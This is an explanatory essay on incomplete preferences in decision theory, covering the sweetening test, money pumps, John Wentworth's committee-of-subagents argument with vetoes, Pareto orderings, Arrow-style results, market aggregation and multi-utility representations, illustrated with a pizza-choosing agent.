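# Conflicting drives with vetoes as a source of incomplete preferences

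## What are incomplete preferences, and how do they differ from indifference and inconsistency?

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. For example, an agent might keep whichever of two pizzas it already has, refusing to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Economists and decision theorists (who study how agents choose, or ought to) have discussed such cases since the 1950s because they don't fit the standard model of a rational agent, in which the agent picks whatever scores highest on a single scale. Many arguments about how advanced AI systems will behave start from the same model, so it matters whether an agent can depart from it without behaving foolishly.

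The pizza agent shows why it can be hard to work out a trained system's goals from its choices. An observer who sees it keep pepperoni will record a preference for pepperoni, and another who started it off with mushroom will record the opposite. If the two pool their notes, they will probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent contradicts itself or does not care which pizza it gets. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, traces the problem to the assumption of completeness. If an agent ranks every pair, then it finds x at least as good as y exactly when it selects x from the two (apart from the usual difficulty of detecting indifference). Without that assumption, inferring preferences from choices is no longer straightforward.

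A similar problem arises when machines learn from people. Developers of language models commonly show a person two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the replies. The choice is forced, so the person cannot reply that the two are incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that the choices of a person who finds the answers incomparable will look irrational in the training data, since she may pick at random and so reverse her choice when shown the same pair again. Their result concerns human choices and does not show that trained systems have incomplete preferences themselves. But a researcher who gives a model forced choices has to interpret the same kind of reversal.

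### Rankings and utility functions

The formal theory starts from one relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce it through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, a person answers that she prefers x, that she prefers y, or that she regards them as equally desirable. Strict preference and indifference then follow from ≽:

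- The agent strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- The agent is indifferent between x and y (x ∼ y) when both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold.

The questionnaire offers no fourth answer, but the notation leaves space for one. If neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds, the two options are incomparable for that agent. Three further properties of the relation do most of the work in what follows:

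- Completeness: for every x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Acyclicity: no chain of strict preferences leads back to where it began, as x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x would.

Transitivity rules out cycles, but preferences without cycles can still violate transitivity. This happens when an agent prefers A to B and B to C but leaves A and C unranked. Osborne and Rubinstein use the term "preference relation" only for a relation that is both complete and transitive. The usual model of incomplete preferences is a preorder, which must be transitive and must treat each option as at least as good as itself, but may leave pairs unranked.

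A utility function u gives each option a number. It represents a ranking when x ≽ y exactly if u(x) ≥ u(y). Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 5, −1 and −17 describe the same ranking as 3, 2 and 1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* (2015) gives a short proof that a utility function can represent a ranking of a finite set of options exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

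In one direction the theorem is immediate. Any two numbers are either equal or ordered, and "greater than or equal to" is transitive, so a ranking that comes from numbers must have both properties. For the other direction, score each option by counting how many options it is at least as good as, itself included. If x ≽ y, transitivity guarantees that x is at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so x scores no lower. If the preference is strict, x also counts itself, which y cannot count, and x scores higher. Completeness ensures that one of these cases covers every pair. (Infinite sets can need a continuity condition as well.)

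### The sweetening test

A single choice can't distinguish indifference from incomparability, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference and may pick either option if it has to choose. The sweetening test tells them apart by adding a small benefit to one option.

If an agent is indifferent between two ten-dollar notes and a one-dollar note is clipped to the first, the agent will always take the first, because any improvement breaks an exact tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the lawyer's pay rises by one dollar, she would rather have the legal career with the dollar than without it, but she still doesn't prefer it to the career as a clarinettist, so she was not indifferent between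 the two careers.

X+ is option X with the dollar added. The agent prefers neither X nor Y to the other, and it prefers X+ to X but not to Y. If it were indifferent between X and Y, transitivity would require it to prefer X+ to Y. It doesn't, so X and Y must be incomparable for it. The philosopher Ruth Chang called this the Small Improvement Argument. The version for preferences is older. R. Duncan Luce presented it in 1958 and credited Howard Raiffa, and Leonard Savage had hinted at it in 1954. The same test works for the pizza agent. If it has mushroom and turns down pepperoni plus a dollar, even though it would take an extra dollar with either pizza, it was not indifferent between the two.

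A gap need not survive every sweetening, and a large enough salary might well win the lawyer over. But a gap must survive some sweetening, and Gustafsson (2022) explains why in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose we take an agent with complete preferences and relabel all its ties as gaps. Its behaviour need not change, and it is no easier to exploit than before, so the label has no practical content. Gustafsson therefore stipulates that a gap withstands at least some souring, a small loss added to one option, and he treats any supposed gap that every souring breaks as indifference. This seems a sensible convention for an observer who can see only the agent's choices.

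The test relies on indifference being transitive, which it may not be for an agent that can't perceive small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a long row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anybody can taste the difference between the first and the last. Suppose an agent scores options on a single scale but registers only differences greater than 1. Let X score 0, Y score 0.8 and X+ score 1.5. The agent prefers X+ to X but sees no difference between X and Y or between X+ and Y. It behaves exactly as the lawyer does, even though it has only one scale. Larger sweetenings help distinguish the two cases, because an addition of more than twice the threshold must break any such false tie, while a real gap in preferences can persist through much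 larger additions.

Philosophers also disagree about what the argument establishes. Some hold that one career really is better, or that the two really are equal, and the chooser doesn't know which. John Broome has defended the view that it is indeterminate which of the usual relations holds, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang herself argues that the options stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls parity. These disputes are about value and apply only partly to preferences, where it is more useful to ask what would close the gap. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes gaps that more information or reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could be resolved in several ways, and gaps that nothing resolves. Its example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or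 the extinction of the giant panda. An agent that lacks only information should reach a stable ranking once it has that information, so its earlier hesitation is not a lasting gap.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that an observer may be able to tell an indifferent agent from an indecisive one by their choices alone. This disputes what economists had commonly believed, that any preferences revealed by choice must be complete. The result depends on relaxing a standard consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under that axiom, if x is ever chosen while y is available, x must remain an acceptable choice whenever y is chosen and both are available. The distinction is harder to draw in practice, and Gerasimou, in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), describes separating strict preference, indifference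 and indecisiveness as a challenging task. It requires at least a pattern of related choices, since a single choice between x and y is compatible with all three.

### Why a missing preference is not a tie

Not every missing preference can be treated as a tie on a single scale, as the sweetening case shows. Suppose the agent prefers X+ to X but has no preference between Y and either of them. Treating both missing preferences as ties requires u(X) = u(Y) and u(X+) = u(Y), so u(X+) = u(X). But the agent's preference for X+ over X requires u(X+) > u(X), so no assignment of single numbers meets all three conditions.

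The counting recipe from the theorem fails on this example. X+ is at least as good as itself and X, so it scores 2. X and Y are each at least as good only as themselves, so they each score 1. These scores rank X+ above Y, a preference the agent does not have. No other numbers would work either, because X+ must score higher than X, so Y's score must be above or below at least one of theirs.

A utility function can still represent incomplete preferences in one direction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on preferences notes, one can require that u(A) > u(B) whenever the agent prefers A to B, without requiring the converse. If X is assigned 1 and X+ is assigned 2, Y could be assigned 0, 1.5 or 7. Each of these functions alone suggests a ranking that the agent lacks, but the full set of such functions recovers the agent's actual preferences under fairly wide conditions, which Robert Aumann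 worked out in 1962.

### Gaps and cycles

Inconsistency is a different defect from incompleteness, which is having too few preferences to rank all the options. An inconsistent agent has preferences that cannot all fit in one ranking, such as a cycle in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The classic argument against such cycles is the money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own ranking than an outcome it could have had.

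Let an agent prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and let it be willing to pay a fee of 1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A:

| Trade | Agent now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0 |
| Gives up A for C | C | 1 |
| Gives up C for B | B | 2 |
| Gives up B for A | A | 3 |

The agent is back with A and has lost 3. Each further round costs it another 3, and the trader can continue for as long as the agent has money and keeps the same preferences. The pump needs two assumptions, both listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on preferences. The agent must be able to combine the options with money or something else it values, and each preferred swap must still be worth some fee to it, whatever has happened earlier.

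Gustafsson accepts that an agent that looks ahead can avoid this loss. It knows that if it accepts B, it will then pay to trade B for A. It prefers C to A minus the fee, so it stops after the first trade. But he also gives a version in which an agent with foresight still loses. The agent again starts with A. The trader first offers to let it keep A for a fee. If it refuses, the trader offers B in exchange for A, and if it refuses that too, he offers C for A. At the last offer the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee, and if the fee is small enough, the agent prefers A minus the fee. So it pays to keep A, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

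People do violate transitivity in practice. Osborne and Rubinstein report about 1,300 responses to an online questionnaire with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Only 15% of the responses were fully transitive, and the median respondent had six inconsistent triples. A quarter of the respondents were inconsistent over a set of three packages, two of which were the same weekend in Paris with the details in a different order. Some apparent inconsistency therefore comes from how a question describes the options, and anyone inferring goals from choices has to allow for that.

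Each of the pizza agent's refusals shows only that the agent does not prefer what it was offered to what it already has, so the two refusals are consistent. Reading "keeps pepperoni" as "prefers pepperoni" and "keeps mushroom" as "prefers mushroom" would give the agent a strict preference in both directions, which the definition of strict preference makes impossible. The trader in the table cannot exploit this agent, because the agent will not make even the first swap. Some money pumps do target gaps, but they depend on an agent that will sometimes trade one unranked option for another.

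### Drives, committees and the status quo

Gaps in an agent's preferences can arise when its drives conflict. A drive is a tendency within the agent that has its own ranking of outcomes, much as someone commissioning a building may rank the designs one way by cost and another way by looks. Calling it a drive does not imply that it is conscious or a separate mind.

A committee is a model of an agent as a set of drives, called members, with a fixed rule for combining their rankings. Suppose one member ranks a over b over c, a second ranks b over c over a, and a third ranks c over a over b. Under majority rule, the committee prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by two votes to one. This is the cycle that a money pump exploits. Under a veto rule, which allows a change only if it makes at least one member better off and none worse off, the same members leave all three pairs unranked.

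The status quo is the option the agent holds, or gets if it does nothing. If an agent ranks every pair of options without ties, the status quo does not affect which option it ends up with from a given menu. An agent with gaps in its ranking may end up with different options depending on the status quo, as the pizza agent does when it finishes one evening with pepperoni and the next with mushroom.

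## How does giving every drive a veto produce incomplete preferences?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, put forward the best-known version of the argument in a 2019 essay called *Why Subagents?*, "subagent" being his word for a drive. He had started from a question about finance. *Why Not Subagents?*, a follow-up he wrote with a co-author in 2023, recalls that he wanted to know what utility function the world's financial markets maximise. He concluded that they need not have one, and that an agent with conflicting drives need not have one either. (The follow-up retracts much of this, on the grounds that the drives could bargain.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

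1. Competition and natural selection tend to remove systems that throw resources away.
2. An agent with cyclic preferences throws resources away, so the systems that survive should have acyclic ones.
3. Acyclic preferences can still have gaps, and an agent that refuses to swap in either direction can't be led round a losing cycle.
4. A committee that changes course only by unanimous agreement has preferences of this kind.
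5. A committee may therefore describe such a system better than a single utility function does.

Wentworth's example is a pizza agent whose committee has two members. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's score | Mushroom member's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
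| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

If the agent has plain cheese and someone offers it pepperoni, the pepperoni member gains and the mushroom member loses nothing, so the agent accepts. It would accept mushroom for the same reason. Once it has either topping, the member that favors that topping vetoes a swap to the other. Neither member objects to a pizza with both toppings.

Giving each option a single score could still respect every preference the agent has, whether pepperoni or mushroom scores higher. Wentworth objects that this approach treats the missing preference as undiscovered, when the committee has no preference between the two.

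Vetoes can also leave the agent without a preference between two options after one is sweetened, or made slightly better. Suppose each committee member values its own topping at five dollars and both value money. If the agent has mushroom and someone offers pepperoni plus one dollar, the mushroom member would be four dollars worse off, so it vetoes the swap. If the agent has pepperoni, the pepperoni member likewise vetoes a swap for mushroom plus one dollar. The agent refuses either swap until the added money reaches five dollars, whereas an indifferent agent would swap for a cent.

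### The veto rule as a ranking

Number the members from 1 to n, and write x ≽ᵢ y when member i finds x at least as good as y. Each member's own ranking is complete and transitive. The veto rule defines the committee's ranking from theirs:

- x ≽ y when x ≽ᵢ y for every member i.
- x ≻ y when x ≽ y and at least one member strictly prefers x to y.

Economists call this a Pareto ordering, after Vilfredo Pareto. Wentworth's wording is slightly looser because it allows any change that leaves no member worse off, even if nobody gains. The two rules differ only on swaps that make no difference to any member.

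The ranking is transitive. If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then every member finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z. Each member's own ranking is transitive, so every member finds x at least as good as z, which means x ≽ z.

The committee's preference relation is also acyclic. Suppose it had a cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x. By transitivity, y ≻ z ≻ x implies y ≽ x, so every member finds y at least as good as x. But x ≻ y requires some member to strictly prefer x to y, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out longer cycles.

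Completeness fails whenever one member strictly prefers x to y and another strictly prefers y to x, because then neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds. If n members ranked the options independently and at random, without ties, they would all agree about a given pair with probability 2^(1−n), which is one half for two members and one sixteenth for five.

Drives within one agent are unlikely to be independent, so its preferences may have far fewer gaps than independent drives would produce. *Why Not Subagents?* has an example in which two people share a pizza. One ranks the toppings sausage, pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, cheese, and the other ranks them sausage, anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom, cheese. They agree on eight of the ten pairs, which leaves gaps only between anchovy and pepperoni and between anchovy and mushroom.

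### The same drives under other rules

Conflict between drives doesn't produce gaps by itself. Consider again three drives that rank x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy, the pattern that gave a cycle under majority rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* uses this pattern to show why it is hard to combine individual rankings into a social one, and Kenneth Arrow opened the modern study of the subject with a three-voter "paradox of voting" in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). What the agent does depends on how it combines the three orders:

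| Rule | Result | Agent has x and someone offers z |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one | Swaps |
| Sum of scores (3 for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third) | x, y and z all score 6 | Could do either |
| One drive picked at random each time | The ranking changes with the drive | Swaps two times in three |
| Veto, with the status quo as default | No pair is ranked | Keeps x |

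Adding up scores produces a tie among x, y and z. Now add x+, a slightly better version of x that every drive ranks just above x. With the four options scoring 4, 3, 2 and 1 in each drive's ranking, x+ gets 9 points, z gets 8, y gets 7 and x gets 6. The new option wins, but x, y and z are no longer tied, even though no drive ranks those three differently than before.

If the agent picks a drive at random for each decision, its choices are unstable. It chooses x over y two times in three, so if it faces that choice twice, it will contradict itself with probability 4/9. Picking one drive and sticking with it would give a complete and stable ranking, but the other drives would have no influence. Under the veto rule, every swap among x, y and z is blocked by at least one drive, but the agent would still swap away from any fourth option that all three drives ranked last.

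One reader of Wentworth's essay concluded from worked examples that the incomplete preferences come almost entirely from the unanimity requirement, not from the subagents themselves. Wentworth mostly agreed, adding that some systems behave like unanimous committees without looking like them.

Social choice theory, the study of rules for combining rankings, gives some reason to expect vetoes anyway. Arrow proposed that a rule should work for any set of individual rankings, rank two options using only the members' rankings of those two, and rank x above y whenever every member does. The scoring rule fails the second condition, because adding x+ changed how it ranked y against z. Blair and Pollak (1982) studied rules that meet all three conditions and never produce a cycle. They proved that when there are more options than members, some member must have a veto over at least a certain number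 of pairs. As the number of options grows, the share of pairs that some member can veto approaches 100%.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, requires the group's ranking to be transitive but allows it to leave some pairs unranked. He proves that there must then be a set of members whose unanimous strict preferences the group always follows. If any two of them strictly disagree about a pair, the group leaves it unranked. The set may have only one member, who is then a dictator. Weymark also gives conditions that single out the veto rule, which he calls the strong Pareto rule.

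These theorems show that vetoes are hard to avoid for an agent that satisfies Arrow's conditions and whose preferences have no cycles. But Arrow proposed his conditions as reasonable requirements for a society's decisions, and a brain or a trained network may not satisfy them.

### What happens to an unranked pair

The veto rule produces a ranking with gaps, and the ranking doesn't determine what the agent does when it faces two unranked options. If the agent has mushroom and someone offers pepperoni, the rule implies only that the committee doesn't prefer pepperoni. The agent could keep the mushroom, toss a coin or let one drive decide without going against the ranking.

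Staying put when the drives disagree is therefore a further assumption. It is natural if we think of a veto as the power to block an action, because nothing then happens without agreement. But it is an assumption about how the ranking leads to behaviour, and the Pareto ordering is compatible with others. Some economists have studied the Pareto extension rule, which treats every disagreement as a tie. It gives the committee the same strict preferences as the veto rule and makes its ranking complete, but the ties are not transitive.

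If the agent keeps its current option whenever a drive vetoes a switch, the order of offers affects where it ends up. Starting from plain cheese, the pizza agent keeps whichever single topping it gets first, unless someone offers it a pizza with both toppings.

Wentworth reads this behaviour as a real preference for the current state, so that the agent prefers pepperoni when it has pepperoni and mushroom when it has mushroom. This is a stronger claim than saying that the agent has no preference and happens not to switch. The two readings predict different behaviour when the agent must give something up to keep its current state.

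Suppose somebody will replace the agent's pepperoni pizza with a mushroom one unless the agent pays a cent. An agent that really preferred the pizza it already has should pay, provided the preference is worth at least a cent to it. The committee can't agree to pay, because its pepperoni member would pay but its mushroom member would rather have the mushroom pizza and keep the cent. An agent that follows the veto rule and does nothing by default therefore ends up with the mushroom pizza.

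Another reader suggested giving the agent a utility function with a term for consistency over time, so that it wants its current pizza to match the previous one. This agent might well pay the cent. Yet it could have a complete ranking of pizza sequences, and its preferences would look incomplete only to someone who compared toppings and ignored the sequence. Wentworth's reading therefore fits awkwardly with his committee, because if the agent really values staying put, a single utility function can include that value. The committee fits better with the weaker reading, in which the agent lacks a preference and does nothing by default.

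The same reader asked which pizza the agent would choose if it had neither and had to pick one, and how close to a mushroom pizza it has to get before it counts as having one. Wentworth replied that the choice depends on internal structure that the preferences leave out. That is a fair answer for a partial model, but it means the veto rule doesn't predict what the agent will do when forced to choose between unranked options.

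### Preferences that depend on the route

Wentworth wants to interpret gaps as staying put mainly because this lets him model path dependence, in which an agent's preferences vary with how it reached its present state. His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. If we ignore where the traveller came from, he seems to strictly prefer each city to the other.

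The contradiction goes away if we include the traveller's last stop in the description of the state. The last stop is a hidden state, meaning that it affects the traveller's choices but an observer who sees only the present city can't see it. "New York" becomes two states, New York from Washington and New York from Philadelphia, and Boston splits in the same way. The traveller prefers New York to Boston when the last stop was Washington, and Boston to New York when it was Philadelphia, and these preferences are consistent.

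Dividing the state also creates gaps in the agent's preferences. The traveller can't move directly from "New York via Washington" to "New York via Philadelphia", because that would mean changing where it has already been. Wentworth argues that an agent cannot have a preference between two such states, and will stay in whichever one it occupies. In general, he divides a state in two whenever the agent's later preferences depend on how it got there, and repeats this until they no longer do.

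Dividing states is so flexible a method that it can hide real mistakes. An agent that pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A seems to go in a circle. If we label the last state "A after three trades" and treat it as different from the original A, the description no longer contains a cycle, but the agent is still poorer. Dividing states seems justified only when the hidden variable is a real feature of the system that we could in principle identify independently of the choices it is supposed to explain.

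### Hidden wealth in a market

A market has a hidden variable of this real kind, the distribution of wealth among its traders. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which Nate Soares based on a debate and a later conversation, illustrates the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who own peppers (p) and mushrooms (m). Their utility functions are:

- Alice: log₁₀ p + ½ log₁₀ m
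- Bob: ½ log₁₀ p + log₁₀ m

Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's function ranks bundles in the same order as p²m, and Bob's in the same order as pm². Suppose the market holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and an outsider offers 10 peppers for 10 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the trade raises p²m from about 1,000,000 to 1,089,000, so the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, it lowers pm² from about 1,000,000 to 891,000, so the market refuses. An observer who sees only the totals would see the market accept the offer in one case and refuse it in the other, without seeing what had changed.

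Knowing the price doesn't remove the problem. The dialogue compares two markets in which a mushroom costs 3 peppers, but it swaps the two people's holdings. At that price, Alice is actually content to hold 6 peppers for each mushroom, and Bob 1.5. The argument still works with the holdings corrected and a more generous offer. If the rich trader has 20,000 mushrooms and an outsider offers 60,000 peppers for half of them, Alice, who would start with 120,000 peppers, accepts, while Bob, who would start with 30,000, refuses.

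In both examples, the two markets start with different distributions of wealth. The examples therefore show that hidden wealth can change a market's decision, but not that the route a market takes can change it without a difference in starting wealth. Soares notes this limitation and writes that he had not constructed an example without it, though he had heard that such examples exist for non-logarithmic utilities.

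### Whether anyone has proved the claim about markets

Wentworth connects his claim to what economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent, a single imaginary consumer who could stand in for the whole market. A commenter objected that his version was an original result that nobody had written down formally, either in the essay or in economics. Neither a literature review nor a bounty had turned up a theorem general enough to prove it.

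Economists had proved closely related results decades earlier. *Social Indifference Curves* (Samuelson, 1956) includes a proof that "community indifference contours", which would join all the total bundles of goods that a society finds equally good, do not exist. As the economist Pierre Lemieux explains the proof, society's ranking must depend partly on who gets what, so the totals are not enough. The only exceptions are when everyone has the same tastes and those tastes keep the mix of goods constant as people get richer, or when a government continually redistributes income to maximise its idea of social welfare.

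In 1953, W. M. Gorman found the exact condition under which total demand depends only on prices and total income. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) state it in terms of Engel curves, which show how much of a good a person buys at each level of income. For each good, all consumers' curves must be straight lines with the same slope. Alice and Bob don't meet this condition because Alice spends two thirds of any extra income on peppers and Bob spends one third. Moving a dollar from Alice to Bob therefore changes total demand, even though total income stays the same.

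Another result comes closer to Wentworth's claim that a market need not maximise anything. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) describe work by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu from 1973 and 1974. Even when each consumer's demand is well behaved, total demand can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, a consistency condition on choices. A single consumer who always had one best affordable bundle could not violate it.

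Jackson and Yariv's own theorem is about a narrower kind of representative. They ask when a weighted average of people's utilities equals the utility that one person of the same general type would get from the average allocation. They prove that for private goods this requires utility to be linear in the goods, which rules out logarithmic functions like Alice's and Bob's. But a market that fails their test might still have a utility function of some other type that describes its choices.

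*Aggregation of Utility Functions* (1958) shows that a community utility function exists if each consumer has a fixed income and maximises a concave, continuous and homogeneous utility function. (With a homogeneous function, scaling up a bundle scales up its utility in a regular way.) Alice's and Bob's tastes can be written in this form, so they would have a community utility function as long as their incomes stayed fixed. This supports Wentworth's diagnosis that the distribution of wealth is the variable that matters.

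Together, these results show that a market's total demand need not behave like one consumer's. Wentworth's version is about a market that accepts and refuses trades in sequence while its distribution of wealth changes. No general formal proof of that version appears to have been published.

### Vetoes that cover only part of a decision

In the dialogue, Soares disputes that a market's totals are the right thing to rank. He argues that we should describe the market's options as assignments of goods to people, so that "Alice gains 25,000 peppers" and "Bob gains 25,000 peppers" are different outcomes. The outcome then includes the distribution of wealth, which the totals hide.

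Wentworth replies that gaps remain even under this description. Suppose one offer would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and another would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first offer because she would lose a pepper, and Bob blocks the second because he would lose mushrooms. Together the offers would have left Alice 2 peppers better off and Bob no worse off. The market behaves as a committee with vetoes, at least if Alice and Bob can't make a side deal, a point on which Soares later persuaded Wentworth.

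A market with millions of vetoes can still function because, in practice, each trader cares only about their own goods. If Alice trades peppers with a neighbour, Bob has no reason to object. Likewise, under the formal rule, a member that is indifferent between two options never blocks a move from one to the other. The number of gaps in the agent's preferences therefore depends on how often its members' concerns conflict, and adding members whose concerns don't overlap need not stop it from making ordinary decisions.

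Wentworth applies the same idea to people. He suggests that a drive usually has a veto only over decisions that directly affect its goal, and thinks this describes well how people respond when asked to trade one sacred value against another. For example, a drive for loyalty might block an offer to betray a friend for money but not influence what the person eats for lunch.

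## Do incomplete preferences show that there is a committee inside?

A committee of drives with vetoes has preferences with gaps but no cycles. Wentworth also argues the converse, that for any preferences without cycles, we can find a committee with vetoes that would produce them. The mathematics behind his claim is sound, apart from one detail, but it doesn't follow that an agent with gaps in its preferences must contain several drives.

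### Building a committee from a ranking

The result goes back to *Partially Ordered Sets* by Dushnik and Miller (1941). A partial order is a transitive ranking that may have gaps but has no ties. A linear extension of it fills every gap, one way or the other, and keeps every preference that was already there. The theorem is that a partial order consists of exactly those preferences that all its linear extensions share. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) gives a proof for finite sets, which runs roughly as follows:

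1. To build a linear extension, take an option that isn't better than any other remaining option, put it at the bottom of the list, and repeat with what is left.
2. Every linear extension keeps the agent's preferences. If each committee member holds one of these extensions as its ranking, the members agree wherever the agent has a preference.
3. Suppose the agent leaves x and y unranked. We can list y and everything worse than y first, which puts x above y. We can equally list x and everything worse than x first, which puts y above x. The committee has a member of each kind, so it leaves the pair unranked too.

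If the agent is indifferent between some options, we can treat each group of tied options as one.

The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of linear orders that reproduce it in this way, which is the size of the smallest possible committee. For the pizza agent it is 2. One member isn't enough, because a single complete ranking leaves no pair unranked. Two are enough, as a graph with the pepperoni member's score on one axis and the mushroom member's on the other shows. Plain cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and the pizza with both toppings at (1, 1). The agent prefers one pizza to another when it is at least as high on both axes and higher on one. Pepperoni is higher on one axis and mushroom is higher on the other, so the agent leaves them unranked.

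The detail about transitivity needs correcting, because preferences can be free of cycles without being transitive. No veto committee behaves like an agent that will swap C for B and B for A but not C for A, because members who all favour A over B and B over C must all favour A over C. *On hybrid order dimension* (2020) proves a general version, in which linear orders recover an acyclic relation only after we add the preferences that its chains imply. Wentworth assumes transitivity by drawing preferences as arrows and counting A as preferred to C whenever a path of arrows leads from C to A. That is a reasonable idealisation, but it wrongly implies that this agent will swap C for A.

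If the set of options is infinite, the committee may need infinitely many members, and a member's ranking might not come from a utility function. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) gives the example of pairs of real numbers in dictionary order, where the second numbers matter only if the first are tied. This is a single linear order, so its dimension is 1, but no real-valued utility function represents it.

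### Many committees fit the same ranking

In some cases we can work out from the ranking how many members we need. Suppose the agent likes every topping, and prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the other's toppings and at least one more. With three toppings available, the agent doesn't rank a pizza with only mushroom against one with pepperoni and olive, so some member must strictly prefer the mushroom pizza. Likewise, some member must strictly prefer a pizza with only pepperoni to one with mushroom and olive.

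These can't be the same member. A single member would have to rank mushroom above pepperoni with olive, pepperoni with olive at least as high as pepperoni, pepperoni above mushroom with olive, and mushroom with olive at least as high as mushroom. It would then rank mushroom above mushroom, which is impossible. The same argument works for any two toppings, so each topping needs its own member.

The dimension gives only the minimum number of drives, and it can be much smaller than the number of conflicts would suggest. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension of a partially ordered set* gives an upper bound, the size of the largest set of options that are all incomparable with one another. For a thousand such options, the bound is a thousand drives, but two are enough if one ranks the options in the reverse order of the other. Finding the minimum is also hard for large sets, since the general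 problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works.

Even when we know the minimum, we usually don't know who the members are. The pizza agent, for example, could have a committee of specialists, who each care about one topping, or a committee of generalists, who like both toppings but disagree about which is better.

| Pizza | Specialist (pepperoni) | Specialist (mushroom) | Generalist A | Generalist B |
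|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Under the veto rule, the two committees accept and refuse the same swaps among these four pizzas. We could also give either committee a third member that just counts toppings. It would never object to a swap that the other two accepted, so the committee's choices would not change.

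Committees that produce the same preferences under the veto rule can still differ in ways that matter. Suppose the agent leaves x, y and z all unranked. Two members with the rankings xyz and zyx would produce this, and so would two with the rankings yxz and zxy. Both members of the first committee rank y second, so y is the natural compromise, while in the second committee it is x.

### Committees that face gambles

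Most real choices involve chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory, suggested in 1944 that dropping completeness would lead to a utility with many dimensions, but they didn't work it out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, did so for lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. They start from a preorder over lotteries and add two axioms:

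- Independence: if p ≽ q, then λp + (1−λ)r ≽ λq + (1−λ)r, for any lottery r and any λ between 0 and 1. Mixing p and q with the same third lottery in the same proportions doesn't reverse or remove the preference.
- Continuity: if pₙ ≽ qₙ at every step of two converging sequences of lotteries, then lim pₙ ≽ lim qₙ.

The set of prizes must also be a compact metric space, a condition that any finite set meets. The theorem is that the two axioms hold if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

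p ≽ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation. It is the veto rule again, with members who each maximise expected utility. If U has only one member, we are back to the usual theory.

Committees that make the same choices among guaranteed outcomes can make different choices when offered gambles. Suppose the pizza agent has mushroom, and someone offers to swap it for a 60% chance of both toppings and a 40% chance of pepperoni alone. The mushroom specialist scores its present pizza at 1 and the gamble at 0.6, so it vetoes the swap. Generalist A's expected score rises from 1 to 2.6 and generalist B's from 2 to 2.2, so the generalists accept.

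Even a complete record of such choices doesn't pin down a single set of utility functions. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets yield the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone, after we add the constant functions to each. Roughly, the agent's choices stay the same if we multiply any member's utility by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include a new member whose utility is a weighted sum of the others'. The topping counter is such a sum, so we can't detect it from choices between gambles either. We also can't learn from those choices how strong a drive is, since multiplying its utility by ten doesn't change them.

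A 2002 manuscript of the article gives several reasons to study incomplete preferences. One is that a single person may be indecisive, and another is that some decision makers are really several agents with different objectives. The theorem covers both cases equally well, so we can't use it to tell which one we are looking at.

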